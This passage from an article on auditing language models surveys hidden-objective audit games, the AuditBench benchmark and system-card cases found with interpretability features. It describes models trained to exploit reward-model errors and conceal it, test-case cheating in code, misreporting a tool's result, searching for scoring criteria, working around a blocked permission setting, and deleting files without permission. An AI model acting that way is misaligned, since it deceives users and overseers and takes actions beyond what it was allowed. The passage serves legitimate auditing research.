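The correlation did not prove that Tulu-3 had learned the habit, so Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts, varying five properties, and read the model's answers. Tulu-3 used the phrase most often when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes used it on coding questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a comparable model, never used it. Jiang and colleagues traced the phrase to a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training examples, but could not tell whether Tulu-3's developers intended the model to learn it.

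The search suggested a behaviour that nobody had chosen in advance, which attribution cannot do. But it used no activations from Tulu-3, so it does not identify the features that produce the phrase in that model. An auditor could find them by pairing answers that contain the phrase with answers that do not. The search also requires access to the training data, and it can find only habits that leave a pattern in that data.

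### Looking for a hidden objective

The OpenAI audits began with a known behaviour. Wang and colleagues also ranked features by comparing activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and the three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading that list might well have become suspicious, but the researchers point out that the case was easy because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and its effect was prominent.

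Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these supposed errors was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it does not belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models instead of 47 separate habits.

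Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to explain the strange behaviour and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors. The table gives the total working time each team needed to discover that the model had learned about the errors.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | SAE features | 1.5 |
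| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | SAE features and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers and a search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Outputs only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

In a prefilled answer, the auditor writes the opening words and the model continues from them. Team 3 used openings in which the model seemed to be planning what not to mention, and the continuations referred to reward models.

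Team 1's only researcher looked through the features that were active on a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors". After almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose top examples were the invented documents. They ranked the features by activation rather than attribution because they had no particular output to explain.

The 1.5-hour figure overstates the advantage of SAEs. The organisers had planned a single team with SAE access and split it only after this researcher had found the answer, so the figure is the time of the fastest member of a larger group. The rest of that group became Team 2 and took longer than Team 3. A follow-up also found that an ordinary semantic search could have replaced Team 1's method. The search ranked documents by similarity of meaning, without using the audited model, and one of the invented documents came 20th when the query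 was the same sentence.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did find cases in which features revealed more than semantic search. When the input was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation with a chocolate recipe, the search usually failed but the active features still led to the documents. The researchers also found 83 features that were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn. An auditor can read through all 83, and two of them concerned errors in reward models.

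One of the follow-up tests was close to a targeted audit. The researchers took an answer that showed the behaviour, steered each feature up and down, and measured the change in the probability of the suspicious text. The reward-model features ranked high, even for errors that the model had not been trained to exploit. The method worked best when the steering was very strong and features were ranked by the absolute size of their effect, because some reward-model features lowered the probability of the behaviour they were supposed to support. The researchers chose these settings already knowing which features should rank high, and they do not know whether the settings would work on another model.

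The game shows more clearly that access to the training data helps. Each successful team eventually found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of one dataset. The game cannot show how much the features contributed, because it had only four teams, which differed in size and background. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released an open version of the model so that others can test auditing methods on it.

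### Comparing tools on 56 models

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent instead and tested it on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained models on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four combinations. With each tool, the agent investigated every model 16 times and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

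With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best addition raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many varied openings of plain text, without the usual chat format, for the audited model to continue. SAEs gave little benefit with any of the four kinds of training. Steering the audited models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because they then produced false admissions of faults, which misled the agent.

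SAEs did help in one case the researchers highlight. A model trained on documents about its opposition to AI regulation revealed that opposition only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16. Two of the methods that use a helper model succeeded in 15 of 16 without access to the model's internals. The model was also one of twelve the researchers had used while developing their tools, so the result may overstate how well the SAE method works.

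In other cases, the agent had useful features but drew no conclusion from them. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE tool reported features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

These results come from a broad survey of active features rather than a class-conditional audit. The tool ran 50 general prompts through each model and listed the 50 most active features at each position, without choosing an output or attributing it to features. If a behaviour appears only when someone mentions a particular law, its features may be inactive on all 50 prompts. The scoring also doesn't penalise false alarms, so the agent can make nine wrong guesses without losing points. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test an agent that first finds a suspicious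 answer and then ranks features by their contribution to it.

### Feature-level audits in system cards

AI developers have begun to use features in this second way, starting from something suspicious a model did. They describe some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the most obvious interpretation of the active features was wrong. A software tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose answer is 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user. They computed an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output. The graph indicated that the model had worked out the correct answer while reading the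 question, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's number.

The deception features became active after the model had written 491, too late to have caused it. Anthropic takes them as evidence that the model then represented its own statement as misleading, and other methods of reading the activations gave the same result. An auditor could tell from the outputs alone that the report was false, but could not have got the graph's explanation from the text. The account does not report ablating the features in the graph, so the explanation remains a well-supported hypothesis.

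In another case, an early version of the same model replied in Russian to a distressed user's English message. A feature for Russia became active near the start of the message, before any direct sign that the user spoke Russian. This suggests that the model inferred the wrong language for the user, rather than making an error while writing the answer. The developer can start by investigating that feature, though its early activity alone does not prove that it caused the switch.

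Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports monitoring on a larger scale. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged training transcripts in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. In one of the remaining transcripts, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer for the criteria it would be scored on.

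A person reading that transcript could have seen the search without any features. The features mainly helped to pick the transcript out of a large collection, and Anthropic gives examples of this but no detection rate. Features can also add information that the text lacks. In a second case, after a safety check blocked a risky permission setting, the model wrote a workaround that left the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. But an automatic description of the activations presented the workaround as legitimate, so the features did not settle whether the model represented it as wrong.

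The researchers investigated what drives destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, by cutting real transcripts just before the action and letting an early version of the model continue. They steered the model with features, and with directions for emotions and character traits, to see which changed how often it took the action. Directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and those for negative emotions made them less likely. A later assessment by Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 also sometimes takes reckless actions while its internal activity represents them as transgressive.

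In the steering experiments on Mythos Preview, features for transgression made the destructive action more likely in some contexts and led the model to hesitate or refuse in others. An auditor who saw such a feature active during a deletion might report it as the cause when it was making the deletion less likely. The auditor should therefore check the sign of the effect in each type of situation before averaging attributions over transcripts.
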